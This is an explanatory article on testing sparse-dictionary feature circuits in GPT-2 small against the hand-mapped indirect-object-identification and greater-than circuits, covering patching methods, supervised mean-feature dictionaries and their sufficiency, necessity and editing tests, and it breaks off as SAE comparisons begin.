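# Testing Sparse Dictionary Circuits Against Known Circuits: Indirect Object Identification and Greater-Than

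## The two hand-mapped circuits and the dictionaries tested on them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. Much of their work on language models involves looking for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and the connections between them that account for one behaviour. Two of the best-known circuits are in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, mapped the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, mapped the circuit for the greater-than task, which completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number above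 37.

Both maps consist of whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. Later work often uses smaller units called features, which are directions in the model's activation space. A second network, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, learns these directions without labels, and the resulting collection is called a dictionary. Nobody has an independent list of the features a language model uses, so researchers have compared circuits made of features with the two older circuits to see whether they match.

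### GPT-2 small and its parts

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs in all. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for every token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and each head and MLP reads it and adds something back. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this:

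$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Circuit research relies heavily on the residual stream being a sum, which makes it possible to measure how much any single head or MLP added to it.

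An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, write out the mechanism in three lines. The head computes a query $q$ at the receiving position, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at every position it can look at. The attention weight on position $i$ is

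$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

with $d_k$ the length of the key vectors, and the head outputs $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. Queries and keys settle where the head looks; values settle what it brings back. An earlier component can therefore influence a head in three different ways, and the IOI circuit uses all three. An MLP has no such reach. It works on one position at a time, through 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small, and it knows about other words only what the heads have already carried there.

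Heads go by layer and number, counted from zero, so that 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer.

### Patching and ablation

The basic tool for finding circuits is activation patching. Researchers save an internal activation while the model runs on one prompt, substitute it for the corresponding activation on a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. The prompts should differ only in the thing under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the options for IOI. If the second prompt uses a different name but keeps the grammar, patching traces where the model stores the names. If it changes only which of the two names is repeated, patching traces the value and position of the indirect object. Patching can't detect a component that has the same activation on both prompts, however much the behaviour depends on it.

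The direction of the copying matters too. Copying activations from the intact prompt into a run on the corrupted one (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse (noising) tests whether the component is necessary for it. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If both heads are necessary, noising either one removes the answer, while denoising only one doesn't restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against treating the two experiments as symmetric, and GPT-2 small does contain heads that can substitute for each other.

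Ablation removes a component's contribution rather than replacing it with the contribution from another prompt. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of reference set determines what the experiment removes.

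Ordinary patching of a head changes everything computed from its output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to a chosen route. For example, to measure the direct effect of head 9.9 on the logits, they replaced its output on the direct path to the logits with its output from another prompt, and held all other heads at their original values. This distinguishes heads that affect the logits directly from those that do so only through other heads.

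All of these experiments need a metric. For IOI it is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the effect of a patch as the difference in such a metric between the patched run and the corrupted run. They recommend the logit difference partly because it can detect components that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, and the IOI circuit has some of these.

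### The IOI circuit

An IOI prompt introduces two people and then repeats one of their names. The repeated name is the subject (S), and the other is the indirect object (IO), which is the correct next token. A third attribute, Pos, records which name comes first. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 single-token first names. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time, although it gave IO an average probability of only 49%. More recently, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported that the model got 79.7% of prompts right. The figures need not conflict, since ranking IO above S is easier than ranking it above every other token in the vocabulary.

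The circuit is easiest to follow with an example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". S1 is the first John, S2 is the second John, and END is the final "to".

First, two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, copy information about "John" onto "went", the word after S1. At S2, two groups of heads then detect that the name has appeared before. The duplicate-token heads, 0.1, 3.0 and the fuzzier 0.10, attend from S2 to S1. The induction heads, 5.5, 6.9 and the fuzzier 5.8 and 5.9, attend from S2 to "went", which they find using the information the previous-token heads copied there. Earlier research had found that induction heads help predict B after a sequence A, B, … A. This circuit instead uses their output as a pointer to S1 and a sign that the name is a repeat.

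At END, four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to S2, with an average attention of 0.51, and pick up this information. Their output changes the queries of the three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. A name mover attends to a name and copies it into the output. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's value and output weights and then the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they path-patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted toward S1. With those heads intact, the name movers attend mostly to Mary (0.59 on average), and the model outputs "Mary".

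Two other heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, the opposite of what name movers do. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss from confident mistakes. The team also found eight backup name movers (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) by accident. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, but 11.2 attends more to S1 than to IO and favours the wrong name.

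That makes 26 heads, covering 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. To test whether the circuit suffices, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, taking the averages over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's value, which is the circuit's reported faithfulness. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model. The fuller circuit does better on a second test, completeness, which measures how closely the circuit and model match after the same heads are removed from both. They matched for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a greedy search for bad cases found sets where they differed by up to 3.09, nearly the entire original logit difference. The circuit therefore misses some of what the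 model does on IOI. Wang and colleagues also did not map the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour.

The team left another gap open, and it matters a good deal for what follows. S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid John, but "avoid John" could mean avoiding the name or avoiding the place where it stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts, in which the names, the order, or both had changed. The resulting logit differences were:

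| | Position signal kept | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Token signal kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The sum $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$ fits these numbers well. Each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the token signal is random. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal.

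The content of the position signal remained unclear. Wang and colleagues guessed that it was the relative position of S1 and S2, because lengthening the text before the names barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before, 3.57 after). But a longer prefix preserves both the order of the two names and the distance between the two Johns, and swapping the names to invert the signal changes both. Neither experiment can distinguish a model that tracks distance from one that tracks which name came first. Later work with features in attention outputs investigated this question.

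### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues built prompts on the template "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", using 120 different nouns, centuries from 11 to 17, and start years whose last two digits, written YY, run from 02 to 98. They limited YY because GPT-2's tokeniser encodes "1700" as a single token, so the model is never given "17" followed by "00", and such years would be unfair test cases.

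Many answers are correct here, so a difference between two logits will not do. The metric is the probability difference,

$$\sum_{y>\text{YY}} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le \text{YY}} p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit year $y$. It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small scores 81.7%. A model that always answered 99 would do well on this measure too. As a guard, Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharply the probabilities jump around the start year ($p_{\text{YY}+1} - p_{\text{YY}-1}$), which came to 6.0%.

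Their corrupted prompts replace the start year's last two digits with 01. On such a prompt, a component that usually boosts every year above YY will boost every year above 01, including wrong ones. Path patching back from the logits with these prompts showed that the last four MLPs (8 to 11) and head 9.1 contribute most. MLPs cannot read from other positions, so attention heads must move the start year's information to them. MLP 9 gets it from head 9.1, and MLP 8 from heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. (Some later lists of the circuit also include head 6.1, which the paper's running text does not mention.) All these heads attend from the end of the sentence to YY, and their outputs point towards the token YY. The heads' values depend mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0.

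The comparison therefore takes place in the MLPs, which have different roles. Hanna and colleagues projected each layer's output onto the vocabulary. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of only the years above YY. MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first fifty years after YY, which limits how long the war can last. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and acts mostly through the later MLPs. MLP 10 acts most directly on the answer. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 56%, while patching its path through MLP 11 reduced it by 16%. For MLP 9, the reductions were nearly equal, at 28% and 32%.

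This made MLP 10 the natural place to look for the greater-than operation. Patching its 3,072 neurons one at a time showed that most have almost no effect on the task. Even the most important neurons don't compute greater-than individually, because a neuron's activation can only scale its one fixed output direction, while the correct pattern of logits changes shape with the start year. The summed output of the top ten neurons gives a rough greater-than, and that of the top hundred or two hundred gives a sharper one.

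When only the circuit received the real prompts and everything else received the 01 prompts, the probability difference was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the original. When the roles were reversed, it fell to −36.6%. The components of the circuit are therefore fairly well established, but what they pass to one another is less certain. Two-dimensional projections of the MLPs' inputs arranged the start years in order, yet removing those dimensions barely changed the model's performance. Erasing all the information about YY that a linear method could find in the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%. The circuit also does not implement a general concept of "greater". Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and incorrectly predicts a later year.

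### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Wang and colleagues note that their circuits are coarser than those in an older conception, where the nodes are features. Feature-level circuits are hard to get from neurons. Single neurons in MLP 10 carry only fragments of the operation, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers who use dictionaries hope that an activation is still a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a set much larger than the number of dimensions, and that a network can learn that set.

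A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $a$, for instance the output of an attention head, and tries to rebuild it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the standard form:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

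Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature, a direction of length 1. The matching entry of $f$ is its coefficient, which the ReLU keeps at zero or above. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The error term, $a - \hat a$, is the part of the activation left out of the reconstruction, and it can contain information that the model uses.

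A transcoder looks almost the same on paper. It takes the input $x$ of an MLP layer and computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

but its loss, as Dunefsky and colleagues define it, compares the result with the layer's output:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

An SAE reconstructs an activation, so its features describe what is present at one point in the model. An SAE trained on the output of MLP 10 might contain a feature for "years above 40", but it would not show how the layer computed it. Finding out would require tracing the input's effect through thousands of neurons, and the result would hold for only one prompt, because the layer responds differently to small changes around different inputs. A transcoder approximates the layer's computation. Each of its features has an encoder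 direction in the MLP's input space and a decoder direction in the output space, so the feature describes a complete step from input to output, and researchers can read its connections to features in other layers directly from the weights.

A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP's output, but the loss doesn't require it to compute that output the same way. The two can agree closely on ordinary text and still compute differently, in which case a circuit traced through the transcoder would describe the transcoder's computation rather than the MLP's. Dunefsky and colleagues caution that the approximation error may lose key information. Their method also takes attention patterns as given instead of explaining them.

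SAEs are better suited to the IOI circuit, and transcoders to the greater-than circuit. The IOI map consists of attention heads, whose outputs an SAE can decompose. In the greater-than circuit, the operation of interest happens inside MLPs, which transcoders are designed to analyze.

### What a known circuit can check

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, or by whether people can make sense of the texts that activate a feature. Makelov and colleagues object that the link between these measures and the features the model uses is only conjectured. Features can also be checked against concepts that humans find natural, such as sentiment, but the model may compute with something else. For IOI, interventions had already shown which variables matter and roughly where the model carries them before anyone trained an SAE on the task.

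Both circuits are also convenient to test against. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned them into explicit graphs, with 1,041 edges for IOI and 262 for greater-than, and used the graphs to score an algorithm that searches for circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) compared attention heads found with SAEs against the same kind of reference. Hsu and colleagues count both tasks among the three standard tasks for evaluating circuits, and IOI is the most replicated task in the field, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this research.

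A feature circuit can agree with a hand-mapped circuit in several ways, some much easier to achieve than others. The two agree on location when the features that matter are in the heads and layers that patching identified, such as the S-inhibition heads or MLP 10. This can happen even if nobody can interpret the features. If researchers attached the dictionary only to those components, agreement on location is uninformative.

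A stricter test is whether the features carry the same variables as the known circuit. In the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, for example, some features should be active when S is John, or when IO comes first. Even a feature that tracks Pos perfectly may have no effect on the model's output. Testing for that effect requires changing the feature's coefficient, which should move the logit difference in the expected direction and by about as much as patching the variable from another prompt does.

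Features can also add detail within a single component of the hand-mapped circuit. They might split one head's output into a name part and a position part, or split MLP 10's computation into ranges of years. The hand-mapped circuit cannot confirm such a split, but it does constrain it, because the parts together must produce the effect that patching measured for the whole component.

A missing step is the hardest result to interpret. If a feature circuit for IOI has name movers but no trace of duplicate detection, the dictionary may have lost the signal in its error term. A feature that is absent from the hand-mapped circuit could be spurious, but it could equally be a real one that patching was bound to miss. Replacing a head's output with its average over prompts with three random names preserves everything those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. A feature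 for "a name comes next" could therefore be essential to the answer "Mary" and still be missed by the method that produced the 26 heads. When Conmy and colleagues ran their search at a more sensitive setting, it returned heads outside the published list, including 9.2 and 11.11, which is one of several reasons to doubt the hand-mapped circuits as answer keys.

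## Supervised dictionaries built from the IOI circuit's own variables

An SAE's score is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how well a dictionary could do on the same task. Makelov and colleagues provided this reference point by building a dictionary for IOI from labels. They knew the IO name, the S name and Pos for every prompt, and they computed one vector for each possible value of each attribute. This dictionary has the same form as an SAE's, so researchers can run the same tests on both.

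The supervised dictionary also tests the hand-mapped circuit in finer detail. If IO, S and Pos are the only information passed between heads that matters for the answer, vectors for those three attributes should be able to replace the heads' activations.

### Mean features

Let $a(p)$ be the activation at one place in the model on prompt $p$, for instance the output of head 9.9 at END, and let $\bar a$ be its average over IOI prompts. The supervised dictionary approximates the activation as

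$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}=\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}=\text{Pos}(p)} = \hat a(p)$$

Each vector is the average activation over the prompts with that value, minus the overall average. For IO name $x$,

$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\mid \text{IO}(p)=x\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big]$$

Makelov and colleagues call this a mean feature dictionary. It needs no training or tuning. They computed separate dictionaries for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit, using 20,000 prompts, and validated them on another 5,000. With 216 names, a dictionary has 216 vectors for IO, 216 for S and two for Pos, and these have to cover about 93,000 combinations of the three attributes.

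A made-up example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose a head's output averages (4, 2) over a balanced set of prompts with three IO names, two S names and both orders:

| Attribute value | Average activation | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|
| IO = Mary | (7, 2) | (3, 0) |
| IO = Anna | (3, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| IO = Kate | (2, 0) | (−2, −2) |
| S = John | (4, 3) | (0, 1) |
| S = Paul | (4, 1) | (0, −1) |
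| Pos = IO first | (5, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Pos = IO second | (3, 2) | (−1, 0) |

For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the reconstruction is (4, 2) + (3, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (8, 3). If the head's real output is (8.2, 2.9), the error term is (0.2, −0.1).

To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, we subtract Mary's vector from the real output and add Anna's, which gives (8.2, 2.9) − (3, 0) + (−1, 2) = (4.2, 4.9). The edit doesn't change the terms for John and the order of the names, or the error term. We can then compare the edited output with the head's output when we run the model on the same sentence with Anna in Mary's place. If that output is (4.3, 4.8), the edit is off by 0.1 in each coordinate.

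The supervised dictionary is less flexible than an SAE. Mary's vector has the same length in every prompt where Mary is the indirect object, whereas an SAE can scale a feature up or down from prompt to prompt. Makelov and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable for IOI, because a name either is the indirect object or isn't.

Because the feature vectors are computed from averages, including an attribute that can't be linearly recovered from a head's activations does no harm. If a linear classifier can't predict the attribute any better than by always guessing the most common value, the average activation is the same for every value, and the attribute's feature vectors shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows. Redundant attributes do cause harm, because the sum counts the same information twice. For example, if we added the gender of the IO name as a fourth attribute, Mary's vector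 would already contain whatever the head encodes about gender.

Correlated attributes cause a similar problem. Suppose that Mary came first in every prompt where she was the indirect object, and that the other names came second often enough to keep the two orders balanced overall. Her average in the example would be (8, 2) instead of (7, 2), because it would include the vector for "IO first", and the reconstruction would then add that vector a second time. The IOI prompts avoid this because the three attributes vary almost independently (not completely, since IO and S can't be the same name).

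For data without this property, Makelov and colleagues recommend choosing all the vectors jointly by least squares to minimise the average of $\|a(p)-\hat a(p)\|_2^2$. This is the reconstruction term in the SAE objective, with the sparsity fixed in advance at three active features. *SAGE* (2024), a later method for evaluating large SAEs, builds its supervised dictionaries this way.

### Sufficiency and necessity

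Makelov and colleagues ran their tests on cross-sections of the circuit, which are groups of heads that play the same role. Intervening on a whole group has a larger effect than intervening on one head. They used six cross-sections: the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads at S2, the values of the S-inhibition heads at S2, the outputs of the S-inhibition heads at END, the queries of the name movers and their backups at END, those queries together with the matching keys, and the outputs of the name movers and backups at END.

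Sufficiency measures whether the model can still do the task when it has only the reconstructions to work with. The test replaces every activation in a cross-section with its reconstruction and compares the average logit difference with the original:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{logit difference with } a \leftarrow \hat a\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{logit difference without intervention}\big]}$$

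GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of about 3.3 on these prompts. If replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads lowered it to 3.0, the sufficiency score would be 3.0/3.3, or 0.91.

This score overstates the quality of poor dictionaries. Suppose mean-ablating the same cross-section leaves a logit difference of 0.9. A dictionary with no features, which returned the overall mean for every prompt, would then score 0.9/3.3, or 0.27. It would score higher at a cross-section where mean ablation reduces the logit difference less.

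The necessity test closes this gap. It deletes the reconstruction and keeps only the mean and the error term, $a \leftarrow \bar a + (a - \hat a)$. If the error term holds nothing relevant to the task, the model should now do as badly as it does under mean ablation. Write $L$ for the average logit difference in each condition:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|L_{\text{mean ablation}} - L_{\text{reconstruction deleted}}\big|}{\big|L_{\text{mean ablation}} - L_{\text{no intervention}}\big|}$$

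Suppose again that mean ablation gives a logit difference of 0.9. If deleting the reconstructions gives 1.2, the score is 1 − 0.3/2.4, or about 0.88. For the dictionary with no features, the error term contains all the variation between prompts, so the logit difference stays at 3.3 and the score is 0.

The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests. This is good evidence for the hand-mapped account of these heads, because it means that a sum of three vectors captures most of the variation between IOI prompts that affects the answer. The tests don't cover signals present in every IOI prompt, because these are part of $\bar a$ and both interventions preserve them.

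Neither test shows that the dictionary represents the three attributes separately. A dictionary with a separate vector for each of the 93,000 combinations of their values would reconstruct the activations at least as well, but changing the IO name would mean replacing the entire reconstruction.

### Editing one attribute at a time

To find out whether the vectors separate the attributes, Makelov and colleagues edited activations in the way the Mary-to-Anna example did:

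$$a_{\text{IO}\leftarrow x}(p) = a(p) + u_{\text{IO}=x} - u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p)}$$

The test is informative only where an activation carries more than one attribute. Many places in the circuit carry both S and Pos, and the queries of name mover 10.0 carry all three attributes.

One check uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict IO, S or Pos from the activations at a single location. After an edit changes IO from Mary to Anna, the IO probe should predict Anna, and the predictions of the S and Pos probes should not change. The probes mostly behaved this way. This is the weaker of the two checks because probes and mean features pick up much the same information. As explained above, an attribute has nonzero mean features only if a linear classifier can detect it. The probe results also don't show whether the model uses the information.

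For each edit, Makelov and colleagues patched in the true activation from a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original only in the attribute being changed. They then checked whether the edited activation led to the same next-token prediction as the patched one. Edit accuracy is the fraction of edits for which the two predictions match, whether or not they are the answer a person would expect.

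Makelov and colleagues computed all the edited activations for a cross-section beforehand and inserted them together. Editing the heads one after another as the model runs can cause errors, because changing an early head also changes the input to later heads, and making the same edit again there may be wrong. They saw this happen between the name movers in layers 9 and 10.

The hand-mapped circuit predicts that an edit's effect depends on where it is made. Changing IO in the name movers' outputs should change the predicted name, while changing S or Pos there should do little. In the S-inhibition heads' outputs, changing S or Pos should disrupt the signal that keeps the name movers from attending to John, while changing IO should have no effect. If an edit changes S and Pos consistently in both the name movers' queries and their keys, the query still matches the key of the repeated name, so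 the name movers should still avoid attending to it.

An earlier version of the paper reports that all supervised edits except those to S agreed with the true patch more than 80% of the time at every cross-section tested. For S, the metric can't reliably distinguish a good edit from a useless one, because the model's prediction without any intervention already agrees with the patched run in most cases. This is probably because the position signal is enough to keep the model's preference for IO, as Wang and colleagues found, so changing the S name alone seldom changes which name the model predicts. High edit accuracy is therefore good evidence that the dictionary has isolated IO and Pos, but weak evidence that it has isolated S.

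### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

A mean feature for "IO = Mary" is interpretable by construction. The reconstruction includes it in exactly the prompts where Mary is the indirect object, so it will score perfectly on any measure of how well it matches that description. Makelov and colleagues instead looked at how the vectors interact inside the circuit, to get a test that the dictionary could fail.

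If a head's query is a sum of four vectors (the mean and one for each attribute) and so is the key, the dot product that sets the attention score splits into sixteen terms:

$$\frac{q^\top k}{\sqrt{d}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_i^\top u_j$$

Here $v_i$ and $u_j$ are the parts of the query and the key, and $d = 64$ is the length of these vectors in GPT-2 small. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the attention score. The averaging procedure fits each vector to activations without regard to attention, so it does nothing to make any of these terms small.

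Makelov and colleagues applied this to the attention of name mover 10.0 from END to the two names. Most of the interactions between attributes turned out to be close to zero. The clear exceptions were:

- S in the query with S in the key, at the position of S1;
- Pos in the query with Pos in the key, at both names;
- IO in the query with IO in the key, at the position of IO.

The hand-mapped circuit predicts the S and Pos interactions. The key at the first "John" is computed before the name is repeated, so it can only encode the name and whether that name comes first or second. The query at END follows the repetition and carries the repeated name and its place in the sentence. The head matches both against the keys to turn attention away from John.

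The IO interaction was new. It is negative, so head 10.0 also lowers its attention to Mary based on the name itself. Because the head suppresses both names by identity, it depends on Pos to tell them apart. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 don't suppress IO in this way.

To find where the IO information in the query comes from, Makelov and colleagues decomposed the connections between heads. The residual stream is a sum, so each earlier head contributes its own term to a later head's query. The only obstacle is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before each head reads it. Makelov and colleagues found that the scale varies little across the dataset, which lets them treat it as a constant $\hat\sigma$. Leaving aside the centring that layer normalisation also does, a feature $u$ in the output of an earlier head then contributes approximately

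$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\,W_Q\big(\gamma \odot W_O\,u\big)$$

to the query. $W_O$ is the earlier head's output matrix, $W_Q$ is the later head's query matrix, and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate.

The S-inhibition heads contribute to the queries of head 10.0 through their S and Pos features and add almost nothing through IO, while heads 9.6 and 9.9 contribute through IO and add almost nothing through S and Pos. So the layer 9 name movers copy "Mary" to END, where head 10.0 uses it to reduce its own attention to Mary. Ablating the IO information in these queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the effect isn't negligible. This suppression may also help explain the backup behaviour that Wang and colleagues found, because without heads 9.6 and 9.9 it would be weaker and head 10.0 should attend to Mary more.

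The S and Pos results support the hand-mapped circuit more strongly than the reconstruction scores do, because they recover its mechanism from vectors that weren't fitted to attention. They also agree with the earlier finding that the position signal matters more than the token signal. But the decomposition describes how the model's scores add up, without intervening on each pair. The near-zero terms also depend on the method, since other ways of computing the dictionary gave less sparse patterns that were harder to interpret.

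### Other choices of attributes

An IOI prompt can also be described by its first, second and third names instead of by IO, S and Pos. These labels contain the same information, but Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary built from them approximates the model's behaviour poorly.

The likely reason is that no sum of vectors for the three names can represent Pos. Suppose a sum $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$, with one term for each name in the sentence, equals 1 when IO comes first and −1 when it comes second. With the names Mary and John, the two prompts with IO first are Mary–John–John and John–Mary–Mary, so their sums should total 2. The two with IO second are Mary–John–Mary and John–Mary–John, so their sums should total −2. But both pairs contain each name once in each position, so their totals must be equal. Pos depends on whether two names match, which a sum of separate contributions from each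 name can't capture. The poor result is therefore evidence that the model's activations contain a linear signal for Pos that the name-by-name dictionary can't express.

Makelov and colleagues also tried a coupled version with two attributes, (IO, Pos) and (S, Pos). This gives every name one vector for when it comes first and another for when it comes second. It can express more than the original version, because "Mary first" and "Mary second" could be unrelated directions. It can also imitate the original by splitting the Pos vector between the two names:

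$$u_{\text{IO}=x,\ \text{first}} = u_{\text{IO}=x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{Pos}=\text{first}}$$

and likewise for S. The fitted vectors came close to doing this. Averaged over each type of head and activation, the reconstructions from the original dictionary explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in those from the coupled one. The difference between a name's two vectors also tended to point in the same direction as the difference between the two Pos vectors. So the data favoured a shared position signal, even though the coupled dictionary was free to learn a different one for each name.

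Other dictionaries could be just as useful and look quite different. The model might represent Mary as a large vector for female names plus a small correction for Mary herself, though Makelov and colleagues tested a version with gender vectors and found no additional benefit. Or each vector might stand for a pair of names, with every name belonging to two pairs, so that identifying Mary requires both of her vectors. Editing would still work, although no single vector would resemble the supervised vector for Mary.

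### The objection that the attributes come from the experimenter

A supervised dictionary contains only the variables its builders chose, so it cannot reveal that GPT-2 small uses some other concept to solve IOI. If the dictionary is then used as the standard for judging SAEs, an SAE that found that other concept might score poorly. Makelov and colleagues call this the central conceptual limitation of their work. They accept that many fundamentally different sets of attributes could be equally consistent with the model's computation.

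Makelov and colleagues reply in part that they chose attributes Wang and colleagues had already identified through interventions, not simply ones that seem natural to people. The dictionary built from those attributes still had to pass tests of reconstruction and control, and the failure of the name-by-name labels shows that a sensible-looking choice can fail. Makelov and colleagues also argue that people have practical reasons to want control over variables they understand, such as which name the model treats as the indirect object. When they later scored SAEs, they allowed any combination of SAE features to carry out an edit, so an SAE could do well without containing the supervised vectors.

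This answers the objection that the method can only confirm what its users already believe. If another variable affected the answer and varied independently of IO, S and Pos, it would end up in the error term and lower both the sufficiency and necessity scores. The argument is weaker when a variable always changes together with one of the chosen attributes. For example, the Pos vector combines order, distance and which name stands before the word "and". The experiments by Wang and colleagues also couldn't separate order from distance. High edit accuracy shows that the vector contains the right signal, but not which of these differences the model uses.

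Finding good attributes without an SAE also takes work. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had already done it. To see whether the method needs such a complete analysis, Makelov and colleagues designed a small task for a four-layer model trained on children's stories. A child in the story loves an animal and a sport, and the text ends with "really loved both". They measured how often the model ranked the right animal above the five other animals, and did the same for sports.

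Patching the residual stream at "both" from a story with a different animal made the model favour the new animal 77.1% of the time. Editing with mean features did so 73% of the time and left accuracy on the sport at 82.8%, compared with 85.5% without intervention. This required knowing only the two attributes and one place in the model where patching had an effect. However, the text followed a rigid template, and Makelov and colleagues don't claim that the method would carry over easily to open-ended text, where nobody can list the relevant attributes in advance.

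## Sparse autoencoders scored against supervised dictionaries on IOI

With a supervised dictionary, we know which vector to subtract and which to add to change the name in an activation from Mary to Anna. An SAE trained on the same head gives us only unlabelled directions, and there may be no single direction for Mary among them. Makelov and colleagues therefore needed a way to edit activations with SAE features without assuming what the features mean.

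In the paper's May 2024 preprint, SAEs controlled the model less well than supervised features did. In the ICLR 2025 version, newer types of SAE were competitive with supervised features, but only when they were trained on IOI prompts.

### Task SAEs and full-distribution SAEs

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the queries, keys, values and outputs of heads in the IOI circuit. They trained the task SAEs on 20,000 IOI prompts. The first of these had 1,024 features each, 16 times the 64 dimensions of the vectors they reconstruct. They trained each full-distribution SAE on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. These SAEs had 8,192 features each. Depending on the location, between 20% and 90% of the features were dead, meaning they were active less than once per million activations.

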